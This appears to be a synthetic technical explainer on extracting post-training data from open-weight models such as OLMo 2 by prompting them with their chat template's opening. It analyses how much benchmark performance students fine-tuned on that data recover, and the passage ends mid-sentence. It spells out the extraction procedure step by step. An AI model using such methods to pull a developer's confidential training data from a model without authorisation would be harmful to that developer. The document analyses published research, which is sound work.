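# Fine-tuning on a Model's Own Extracted or Synthetic Data: How Much of the Original Benchmark Performance It Reproduces

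## What post-training adds to a model and how its reproduction is measured

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build the models behind chatbots in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term for all training after pre-training.

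Post-training uses instructions paired with good answers. It needs far less text than pre-training, but this text is harder to obtain, and most developers keep theirs secret. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had publicly available post-training data as of November 2024. But a finished model, when prompted with the right opening, will write instructions and answers that resemble those in its training set. Anyone with the model's weights can collect these extracted data and train a fresh copy of the base model on them. If this copy (the student) performs as well as the original, keeping the data secret gives the developer little protection.

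### From base model to assistant

OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient test case because the institute published the training data along with the weights. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe how they made the version with 7 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on 3.9 trillion tokens, then ran a shorter "mid-training" stage on 50 billion better-chosen tokens, three times over, and averaged the results. Post-training followed in three stages:

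- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to predict given answers to given instructions. The OLMo 2 mixture holds 939,104 prompts.
- **Preference tuning.** The model sees two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The method here, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the probabilities before this stage began. The 7B model used about 367,000 prompts.
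- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** The model writes its own answers and receives a reward only when a program confirms success, such as a correct solution to a maths problem.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's next generation of models, uses the same three stages and includes a variant trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The line between base model and post-training is blurry. About a sixth of OLMo 2 7B's mid-training mix was already instruction data, and another fifth was mathematics, much of it written by models. In one trial, Walsh and colleagues trained a pre-trained 7B model on 576 million tokens, roughly a third of them maths, and its score on 200 grade-school maths problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5. *It's All Training* (2026) pre-trained a 600-million-parameter model entirely on text written by other models. That model followed instructions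 and answer formats with no separate post-training, while otherwise identical models pre-trained on web text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had some post-training. A student starts from the base model, so it already has whatever the developer put in before post-training.

Most copying experiments use SFT alone, which makes its loss function worth stating exactly. Take a dataset of $N$ pairs. Pair $n$ has a prompt $u_n$ and a response of $T_n$ tokens, $y_{n,1}$ to $y_{n,T_n}$, and all the responses together have $T$ tokens. The standard loss, as Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, define it, is

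$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}\log p(y_{n,t} \mid u_n, y_{n,<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model assigns and $y_{n,<t}$ stands for the response tokens before the $t$-th. In words: go through every response token, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and average. The prompt appears only behind the bar, as something the model conditions on. Its own tokens contribute nothing to the loss, and practitioners call this masking the prompt.

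Masking prompt tokens is more a convention than a necessity. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different loss weights on prompt and response tokens, and conventional masking did not give the best average in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, also saw no gain from masking when they fine-tuned a Finnish-English model. When a student is trained to copy a model, its training recipe has to match the original's, because otherwise a gap in scores may come from the loss rather than the data.

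### The chat template

A chat model receives a whole conversation as a single string. Special tokens in the string mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end, and together they form the chat template. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, split the input into three parts:

$$x = T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post-query}}$$

Here $q$ is what the user typed and $\oplus$ joins strings. For Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, the pre-query part is a header that marks the start of the user's turn. The post-query part ends that turn and marks the start of the assistant's.

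When the model receives only the pre-query part of the template, it continues the text with a user's question, because that is what normally follows the header. It then writes a token that ends the turn. When the model is run again with that question in the full template, it writes the answer. Because sampling is random, repeating these two steps gives a different question and answer nearly every time.

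The questions resemble post-training data in particular because developers typically introduce the template only at that stage. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, checked this on OLMo 2 13B. They generated 1,000 texts from the template's opening and 1,000 from the bare token that starts any document, then looked up the closest post-training example for each. They measured closeness with embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, on which identical texts score 1. Texts generated from the template's opening averaged 0.892 and those from the bare token 0.857, a modest difference in the expected direction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites comparisons of the internals of base and chat models, which suggest that much of what chat training adds is found at the template tokens.

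If developers mask the prompt, the SFT loss never trains the model to write instructions, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning also score only answers. Xu and colleagues report that the method still gets such models to write instructions. They guess that the models retain an implicit memory of how instructions are distributed, but leave the question open.

The trick also requires control over the raw input string, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Companies that serve closed models add the chat template themselves, so Barbero and colleagues limit their claims to open models.

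### The experiment in five steps

1. **Sample.** Feed the template's opening to the finished model (the source model) many times and collect instructions with answers.
2. **Filter.** Have a second model throw out or repair examples that are broken, incomplete or wrong.
3. **Train.** Run SFT on a fresh copy of the base model with the filtered examples, using the developer's own settings.
4. **Evaluate.** Test the student on the benchmarks the developer used, with the same prompts.
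5. **Compare.** Set its scores beside those of a model trained on the original data, and beside those of the base model.

Barbero and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 7B as the student. It came close to the original on most benchmarks but fell well short on following exact instructions.

Most comparisons in this literature draw on the same nine benchmarks. Walsh and colleagues report the scores below for OLMo 2 7B after SFT and after all three stages.

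| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions, many on obscure subjects | 23.6 | 23.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 48.6 | 56.5 |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Logical deduction and multi-step reasoning, 23 tasks | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| DROP | Reading a passage and reasoning over its details, often with numbers | 59.6 | 60.5 |
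| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 74.6 | 85.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with demands a program can check, such as a word count or JSON format | 66.9 | 72.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests; a judge model compares the answers with a reference model's, adjusting for length | 10.2 | 29.1 |

Training after SFT hardly changes knowledge scores but nearly triples the AlpacaEval 2 score, so it matters a lot which version of the original a student is compared with. A student trained only by SFT that scored 80 on GSM8K would score above the original's SFT version but below the finished model. The fair comparison is with the SFT version, since both have had the same kind of training.

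Scores also vary with the random seed. When Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT runs, changing only the seed, their 8B model's average score stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, but their 70B model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Most copying experiments train one student once, so a gap of a point or two on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a real difference.

IFEval has a strict score and a loose score that allows small deviations. Papers differ in which one they report, so their results may not be directly comparable. OLMo 2 reports the loose score.

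### The recovered share

The obvious way to say how well a copy did is to divide its score by the original's. This flatters the copy, because the base model had a score before anyone post-trained it. The recovered share subtracts that starting point:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{original} - \text{base}}$$

A student can score close to the original model while recovering little of what post-training added. Suppose the base model scores 58.5 on a benchmark, the original 60.0 and the student 58.8. The student reaches 98% of the original's score but recovers only 0.3 of the 1.5 points that post-training added, or 20%. On another benchmark, the base might score 20, the original 60 and the student 50. That student reaches only 83% of the original's score but recovers 75% of the post-training gain.

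The measure becomes unreliable when post-training adds little. In the first example, a one-point change in the student's score due to chance would move the recovered share by 67 percentage points. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses a formula with the same structure for a different purpose, and warns that a near-zero denominator turns tiny changes into enormous percentages.

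The denominator can even be negative. OLMo 2 7B scored 63.7 on MMLU and 60.9 on DROP as a base model, above its SFT scores on both, although the prompts differed. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model outperformed its instruction-tuned version on every type of fact tested, and *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found base models ahead in most categories of a medical benchmark. In such cases there is no gain to recover, and a student's matching the original shows only that its training did no more damage than the original's post-training.

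The base score also depends heavily on the prompt. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small base models inside a chat template, and again without the template but with a few worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K the base models averaged 20.4 with the template and 45.0 with the examples, against 87.0 for the developers' own post-trained versions. A student that scored 60 would have recovered 59% of the gain over the first baseline and 36% of the gain over the second. Part of the difference is due to format alone. For example, one base model scored 8.5% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. A low base score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or only that it does not put its answer where the grader looks. Worked examples help to separate the two, so the few-shot baseline is more informative for knowledge and reasoning.

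### Three meanings of "reproduce"

When people say that a student model "reproduces" the original, they may mean that it gets equal benchmark scores, that it behaves the same way, or that its owner now holds the same data. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Matching the original model's benchmark scores is the easiest kind of reproduction to show, but also the weakest evidence that the models are equivalent. In Rank and colleagues' tests, an AI agent post-trained the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, where Google's own post-trained version gets 67%. The agent trained its model only for that benchmark, so we shouldn't expect it to match Google's as an assistant.

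Two models behave the same only if they also respond alike to requests that no benchmark contains, and small differences in fine-tuning data can change those responses. Laubrock took a fine-tuning dataset and added 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. The resulting model was better at classifying newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it swapped the two labels. None of the nine benchmarks above would show this change.

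Equal scores also do not show that two models had the same training data. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same base model, but Lambert and colleagues assembled their own data mixture for Tülu. The two models score 55.0 and 55.1 on TruthfulQA, 62.6 and 61.5 on DROP, and 82.4 and 80.6 on IFEval, respectively, though their AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by ten points.

Evidence about the data has to come from other measurements. One approach compares the extracted text with the original collection, if that is public. Barbero and colleagues count a close match in content and structure as memorised even when the wording differs, and they explicitly do not claim that a model "contains" its training data. Another approach tests whether a model trained on particular documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran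 the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with thousands of documents inserted by coin flip. Even with an ideal comparison model, their main test detected only 3.8% of the documents seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Training on a collection was much easier to detect, and 13 matched pairs of inserted and held-out documents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

"Human-curated" means that people chose the data, not necessarily that they wrote it. Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers if a human or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write many of the rest. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes synthetic data as well established in post-training because human annotation is costly or slow. So when a student trained on extracted data performs about as well as one trained on a "human-curated" set, both have often learned from model-written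 text, which makes the result less surprising than it sounds.

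## Retraining when the original data are public: OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero

A student's scores are hard to interpret without a second student trained on the original data under the same conditions. Few developers publish the data needed for this comparison. Barbero and colleagues made it twice, first with supervised fine-tuning on OLMo 2 7B and then with reinforcement learning on a maths dataset released with Open-Reasoner-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an open model trained by reinforcement learning from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model.

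### Two students from one base model

For the SFT experiment, Barbero and colleagues gave an OLMo 2 model the opening of its chat template and let it write at the default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They collected about 930,000 examples, to match the 939,000 in the original mixture, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 for "basic filtering and processing". They then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model separately on the original data and the extracted data, using the Allen Institute's code and settings for both runs.

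The two datasets have nearly the same number of examples, but the original run covered about 1.3 billion tokens and the extracted run about 850 million, because the filtered samples were shorter. With the same settings, the student therefore made about as many updates as the baseline, but on a third less text. The settings also favoured the baseline, because Walsh and colleagues had chosen the learning rate by trying several on the original data, and nobody tuned the settings for the extracted data.

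### The scores

The table gives scores for the checkpoint the Allen Institute released after SFT, the baseline Barbero and colleagues trained on the same data, and the student.

| Benchmark | Released SFT checkpoint | Baseline (original data) | Student (extracted data) | Student minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 49.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | +2.2 |
| MMLU | 61.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 | −0.7 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 | −3.7 |
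| GSM8K | 74.1 | 73.8 | 78.5 | +4.7 |
| PopQA | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.9 | −0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.6 | 51.1 | 55.3 | +4.2 |
| IFEval | 65.6 | 66.2 | 50.3 | −15.9 |
| DROP | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 50.4 | 50.9 | 49.7 | −1.2 |

On average the student is 1.2 points behind the baseline, but this average combines a very large loss on IFEval with several gains on other benchmarks. Without IFEval the student is ahead, 49.6 to 48.7. On IFEval it met the demands of 272 of the 541 prompts, while the baseline met those of 358. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their sampling produced too few examples of this kind.

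The student's drop from 20.8 to 17.1 on MATH, which consists of competition problems, is easy to overlook because both scores are low, but it is 18% of the baseline's score. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the student answers 62 more of the 1,319 correctly than the baseline does, so it is too broad to say that the extracted data preserved performance on maths.

The first two columns show two models trained on the same data, so the differences between them give a rough idea of how much scores vary when the data don't change. The two models agree to within 0.6 points on six benchmarks, but differ by 1.7 on PopQA and 2.5 on TruthfulQA. Some of the 4.2-point gain on TruthfulQA may therefore be noise. Scores also depend on which test questions were chosen. If the questions are a random sample, the IFEval gap is about 5.4 standard errors and the GSM8K gain about 2.8. Neither figure accounts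 for variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one run on extracted data.

The 1.2-point gap in the average appears to be larger than the usual variation between runs, but no larger than the effect one poor training decision can have. Walsh and colleagues list three 7B development runs with the same data and settings, and their averages lie between 49.6 and 50.0. Averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it lowered the average score by 1.5 points in an otherwise identical configuration. Removing all multilingual data from the mixture lowered it by about half a point. The averages for these development runs cover a somewhat different set of benchmarks, so the comparison is approximate.

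The comparison omits two of the ten measures in OLMo 2's own evaluation: AlpacaEval 2, which scores answers to open-ended requests, and a set of safety tests. The omission matters because most of the remaining eight benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, which a model largely acquires before post-training, and only IFEval directly tests whether the model does what a user asks. The paper's abstract describes extracted data as useful for improving long-context reasoning, safety, instruction following and maths. The OLMo 2 table has no test of long-context reasoning or safety, and it shows a large loss in instruction following and mixed results in maths.

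The abstract's summary, that the student recovered "a meaningful amount of the original performance", is fair. Barbero and colleagues posted the preprint on 21 October 2025 and revised it two days later. For its presentation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they added a lay summary with no new scores. In it, they say they trained "a brand-new AI model", which is more than the experiment supports. They started from the Allen Institute's finished base model, which had already gained most of the abilities these benchmarks measure from pre-training on trillions of tokens.

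### What the base model could already do

The recovered share is the student's gain over the base model divided by the original model's gain. Barbero and colleagues did not test the base model, so its scores have to come from other papers. Walsh and colleagues report them for MMLU, DROP and GSM8K, and *Olmo 3* reports them for BBH and a version of MATH.

| Benchmark | Base model | Gain from original data | Gain from extracted data | Recovered share |
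|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 | +6.3 | +11.0 | 175% |
| MATH | 19.1 | +1.7 | −2.0 | negative |
| BBH | 49.6 | −0.2 | +2.0 | no gain to recover |
| MMLU | 63.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 | no gain to recover |
| DROP | 60.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | no gain to recover |

On three of the five benchmarks, SFT on the original data did not improve on the base model. Across all five, the base model averages 52.2, the baseline 52.9 and the student 53.4. A student that had learned nothing from the extracted data and forgotten nothing would therefore have averaged within a point of the baseline. The student's close match to the baseline on MMLU and DROP is thus not evidence that extraction worked.

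The GSM8K row is the most trustworthy because the base-model test and the later tests both gave eight worked examples with step-by-step solutions. *Olmo 3* also reports a base score of 67.1, very close to the figure from Walsh and colleagues. The student gained more from the extracted data than the baseline gained from the original. Test conditions differ more on the other benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, the base model saw five example questions, while the post-trained models saw none and had to reason in writing before answering.

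For IFEval, where a recovered share would be most informative, neither report gives a base score. The formula still sets an upper limit. If the base model scored $b$, the share is

$$\frac{50.3 - b}{66.2 - b}$$

which shrinks as $b$ grows. With $b = 0$ it is 76%, so the student recovered at most about three quarters of what the original data added. If the base model already met the demands of 20% of the prompts, the share is 66%, and at 30% it is 56%.

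All these shares mix scores from different test set-ups, which can be a serious problem. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared preference-tuning datasets and used OLMo 2 7B's SFT checkpoint as one of its starting points. It tested the checkpoint with a different evaluation program from the one the Allen Institute used. The published scores for this model are as follows.

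| Benchmark | Barbero and colleagues | Walsh and colleagues | Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 74.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 25.3 | 7.6 |
| BBH | 49.5 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| MMLU | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| IFEval | 65.6 | 66.9 | 67.4 |

The TruthfulQA score barely changes, while the highest MATH score is more than three times the lowest. The GSM8K score of 62.8 is below the base model's 67.5 in the Allen Institute's tests, so anyone comparing the two would conclude that SFT had made the model worse at arithmetic. Part of the difference on GSM8K may come from the prompt, since Djuhera and colleagues gave five worked examples and the Allen Institute gave eight.

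The disagreement over MATH affects how to interpret the student's loss on that benchmark. Barbero and colleagues cite the OLMo 2 report for their score of 20.7, but the report's stage-by-stage table gives 25.3. That table uses flexible answer matching, which accepts correct answers written in different ways. A stricter grader would explain the lower score, though neither paper discusses the difference. The 4.6-point gap is larger than the student's 3.7-point loss. All three models in the retraining experiment went through the same pipeline, so the loss is real under that grader, but it could come partly from how the student writes its answers rather than how well it solves the problems. Regrading the saved outputs with both kinds of matching would settle this with little work.

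### Which model wrote the samples?

Barbero and colleagues do not clearly state whether the OLMo 2 7B SFT checkpoint generated the data used to train the fresh 7B model, as the phrase "training on a model's own data" suggests. They describe the data only as extracted "from the model". To compare samples with the training set, they generated a million samples from the 13B model. Light filtering would reduce these to roughly 930,000, so the 7B model may well have been trained on this set, though this is an inference from the numbers. The paper also does not specify which training stage the source model had reached.

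The source model's size and training stage greatly affect how good a teacher it would be. Walsh and colleagues report these scores. DPO is the preference tuning that follows SFT, and the final model has also had reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Student | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final | 13B SFT | 13B DPO | 13B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
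| TruthfulQA | 55.3 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| BBH | 51.6 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| MATH | 17.1 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
| IFEval | 50.3 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| PopQA | 24.9 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| DROP | 59.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

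The student beat the baseline only on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and BBH, and later training raised the 7B model's scores on all three. Preference tuning accounted for most of the increase, adding 8.0 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on TruthfulQA. Djuhera and colleagues saw the same pattern under their own test conditions, where preference tuning alone, on the Tülu dataset, raised the SFT checkpoint from 62.8 to 73.8 on GSM8K and from 48.6 to 56.0 on TruthfulQA.

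If the source was the final model, its answers would reflect preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and a student trained on them with plain SFT would pick up some of those effects. The student would then have learned from better answers than the original SFT data contained. Its gains would still come from copying, but they would not show that training on extracted data works as well as training on the original data.

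The GSM8K score gives this explanation some support. The student scored 78.5, higher than both the 7B and 13B SFT checkpoints, so if its source had only gone through SFT, the student outperformed its source. That is possible, especially if Gemini removed or corrected wrong answers, but the score would be unsurprising if the source had also gone through preference tuning. The TruthfulQA score is less informative because the 13B model already scored 57.1 after SFT.

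The MATH and IFEval results count against the later-stage explanation. Later training raised scores on both, and the Allen Institute's reinforcement learning used training problems from GSM8K and MATH as well as prompts with checkable constraints. A student of the final model might be expected to gain on all three benchmarks, but it gained only on GSM8K. The explanation therefore needs a second assumption, for instance that the source model rarely wrote competition problems or constrained requests when it could choose the subject. Shorter samples may also have hurt the student on MATH, where solutions tend to be long. Repeating the experiment with the 7B SFT checkpoint as the source would separate these possibilities.

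Gemini's part in the experiment is just as unclear. The extracted examples printed in the paper show that some processing was necessary. One problem asks for the sale price of saris listed at 400 rupees after successive discounts of 10% and 5%. The model set up the right product, calculated it as 324 instead of 342, and then chose 338 from the options. Another example runs from question to answer to explanation with no marker for the assistant's turn, which SFT code needs to locate the start of the answer. "Processing" could mean splitting such text in two, or it could mean rewriting it, in which case the student learned partly from Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model than any OLMo 2. Without the prompts given to Gemini, or the share of samples it changed, readers can't separate the source model's effect on the results from Gemini's.

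The SFT checkpoint is the right comparison for judging the data, but someone copying a model to use it would care more about how close the student comes to the final model, which is what the Allen Institute offers to users. The final 7B model averages 55.4 on the eight benchmarks, 5.7 points above the student, though the disagreement over MATH scores may account for about half a point of that gap. On GSM8K, the student recovers 175% of the gain from SFT but only 62% of the gain from all of post-training.

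### Extracting questions for reinforcement learning

The second experiment avoids some of these problems, because Barbero and colleagues trained the source model themselves. It went as follows.

1. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model by reinforcement learning on the 57,000 maths problems of the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset.
2. They gave the resulting model the opening of its template 100,000 times and collected what it wrote.
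3. Gemini 2.5 filtered out invalid, incomplete or incorrect samples.
4. They drew 57,000 problems at random from the rest and trained a fresh Qwen2.5 7B base model on them, again by reinforcement learning.
5. They tested both models on AMC (American school competitions), MATH500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH), Minerva Math (quantitative science problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems).

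They describe the student's results as comparable to the source model's on these benchmarks, and say that extraction recovered "most of the performance". The source in this test was a model they trained themselves on the Open-Reasoner-Zero problems, not the released Open-Reasoner-Zero model. Source and student therefore have the same size and start from the same base model, and no later training stage can account for the student's scores.

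Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs much less from the source model than SFT does. The student writes its own solutions, so the data supply only a question and a final answer to check them against. In SFT, the student learns to predict every token of the given answer, so it can pick up the answer's errors, style and length.

The algorithm, Dr. GRPO, is a variant of group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, and solution $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if not. The solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

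$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO drops this step because it gives problems different weights according to their difficulty.)

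A training problem is therefore useful if the model sometimes solves it and the answer key is correct. It doesn't have to match anything in the original dataset. An invented problem of similar difficulty works as well, and the source model's reasoning can be discarded. This may be why Barbero and colleagues got good results from what they call a small model trained on a relatively small dataset. The quality of the source model's solutions also doesn't limit the student, because the student never imitates them.

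Wrong answer keys are the main danger. A wrong key that the student never reproduces only wastes the problem, because every attempt earns zero, but if the student tends to make the same mistake, training rewards it. This is a realistic worry when the source and student were trained from the same base model and may share its weaknesses. Gemini's removal of incorrect samples addresses this, but a stronger model therefore helped determine what counted as correct. At least 57,000 of the 100,000 samples survived, so the filter rejected at most 43%.

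The prompt also contained more text than in the OLMo 2 experiment, where the template opens with special tokens alone. The Open-Reasoner-Zero template is a paragraph of English that describes a user asking a question and an assistant reasoning about it, includes an instruction to mark the final answer, and ends by introducing a problem. Any capable language model might continue such a text with a maths problem, so the prompt explains some of the output. The model's memory of its training explains some of the rest, since Barbero and colleagues found training problems reproduced word for word in samples from the released Open-Reasoner-Zero model.

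Both experiments lack a third student, trained on an equally large public dataset unrelated to the original data. This could be 57,000 competition problems from another source for the reinforcement learning experiment, and an open instruction collection built by someone else for OLMo 2. If that student scored as well as the one trained on extracted data, many datasets could produce the same benchmark performance, and the developer's own data would have little value to protect. If it scored clearly worse, the extracted data must contain something specific to the original.

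## Why instruction following falls short: evidence from removing and adding data

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the OLMo 2 student lost 15.9 points on IFEval because its training data contained too few instruction-following examples, and they expect adding some curated data would help. They tested neither idea, but other groups have come close to testing both by removing such examples from one training mixture and adding them to others.

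### What IFEval rewards

The checkable demands in IFEval's prompts come from 25 templates, such as avoiding commas, including certain keywords or writing exactly three paragraphs. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the 541 prompts contain one demand, 179 contain two and 57 contain three.

A model passes a prompt only if its answer meets every demand, which could exaggerate a small difference between models. Suppose a model meets each demand with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its expected score is then

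$$\frac{305p + 179p^2 + 57p^3}{541}$$

The baseline's score of 66.2 corresponds to $p \approx 0.76$ and the student's 50.3 to $p \approx 0.62$. The student therefore fails about 38% of individual demands, compared with about 24% for the baseline, so all-or-nothing scoring explains little of the gap.

IFEval scores also depend heavily on whether a model was trained on these particular templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new templates. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B scored 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench, and an OLMo 2 Instruct model scored 61.7 and 16.7. The new demands are harder, which explains some of the difference, but Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's templates. A training set without those templates could therefore produce a low IFEval score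 even if it is good in other ways.

### Removing the targeted examples

Lambert and colleagues created a dataset for exactly these templates when they built Tülu 3. They started with 33 handwritten instructions, one or two for each of the 25 types. They then gave GPT-4o one of these instructions and a persona, a short description of an imagined person such as a machine-learning researcher, and asked for a new instruction. Using about 250,000 personas from a public collection kept GPT-4o from repeating the same few instructions. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, for a total of 29,980 pairs. The same method produced 219,940 maths examples and 34,999 Python examples.

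OLMo 2's SFT data almost certainly include this set. The Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 examples and OLMo 2's has 939,104. The difference of 240 equals the number of hard-coded examples in the Tülu 3 mixture, which suggests that the Allen Institute removed only those.

Lambert and colleagues removed one part of the mixture at a time and retrained Llama 3.1 8B to see what each part contributed. The second column below shows the total of the sizes they list for each part.

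| Data removed | Examples removed | IFEval | Average of 12 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 100,000 | 70.1 | 58.9 |
| Safety data | 110,983 | 71.0 | 58.0 |
| Maths data | 334,252 | 70.6 | 58.2 |
| All persona data | 284,919 | 53.6 | 58.6 |

Removing the persona data lowers IFEval by 19.2 points but the average of all twelve measures by only 1.5. The IFEval drop alone would lower the average by 1.6, so the other eleven measures rose very slightly on average. The extracted-data student shows the same pattern, with a large loss on one measure and a small net gain across the rest.

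The ablation removed maths problems (77% of the persona data) and Python exercises as well as the 29,980 instruction-following examples. Removing all the maths data lowered the IFEval score by only 2.2 points, about as much as removing the safety data or WildChat. Python exercises are unlikely to teach a model to follow constraints such as avoiding commas, so the instruction-following examples probably account for nearly all of the fall, although Lambert and colleagues did not remove them separately.

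The two losses are similar in size. The ablated Tülu model lost 26% of its IFEval score, and the extracted-data student scored 24% below its baseline. Both also scored lower on MATH and higher on BBH, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, though the ablation changed those four scores by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. This is roughly the result one would expect if the extracted data contained hardly any constraint examples.

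Models of this size trained on general instruction data often score near or below 50 on IFEval. Lambert and colleagues list three other SFT-only models, built on Llama 3 8B base models with different data, that score 34.9, 42.3 and 52.7. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) describes an instruction-tuned adapter (a small set of trained weights added to a model) that did no better on IFEval than the base model. Its success rate on instructions about language fell from 0.5 to 0, though this figure is based on few test cases.

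The Tülu ablation measures how much a model loses when these examples are missing, but it can't establish that the extracted data lacked them. Any fault that kept the student from learning the demands would have a similar effect. The ablation also used a different base model, and the two results, 19 and 16 points, may be close partly by luck.

### How many constraint examples would sampling return?

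Suppose someone draws $N$ samples from the source model. Let $s$ be the share of constraint examples in the original data, $r$ the rate at which the model writes them relative to that share, and $k$ the fraction of them that survive the filter. The expected number in the final dataset is

$$n = N \cdot s \cdot r \cdot k$$

The constraint set is 29,980 of 939,344 examples, so $s$ is about 3.2%. With $N$ = 930,000, the formula gives the following.

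| Assumption | Constraint examples | Average per template |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling, nothing filtered out | 29,700 | 1,190 |
| Model writes them at a tenth of their original rate | 2,970 | 119 |
| The same, and the filter drops half | 1,480 | 59 |

In the last case the student is trained on about a twentieth of the original number, although the full dataset is nearly as large as the original. Barbero and colleagues give no figures for $r$ or $k$, so the tenth and the half are only illustrations.

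Random variation in sampling cannot cause such a loss. Under faithful sampling, an average template would appear about 1,190 times, with a standard deviation of about 34. A large shortfall would occur only if the source model consistently generated too few of these prompts, and there are several reasons to expect that it does.

One explanation is that SFT didn't teach the model how often such prompts occur if the developer masked them during training. When the model writes a user's question, it then relies more on what it learned in pre-training, where such requests are uncommon.

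Barbero and colleagues' coverage results also support this. They looked up the closest generated sample for every post-training example and found that the model reproduced some examples much better than others. It did better when similar text also appeared in pre-training or mid-training, and apparently also when the post-training data contained many versions of the same problem. Maths problems have both advantages, but an instruction to avoid a usual format probably has neither. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against normal practice, describes some such instructions as exceedingly rare in standard SFT data, though it bases this on its team's annotation experience and gives no count.

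The form of the prompts may also matter. A demand is often a short addition to a request that is already complete, such as "use at least 300 words" after a request for an essay. If the model ends the user's turn one sentence early, it produces a good example with no demand in it, and no filter would detect the omission.

Sharper probabilities also hurt rare types more than common ones. At temperature $\tau$, a model that would choose between two kinds of prompt with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ instead chooses the first with probability

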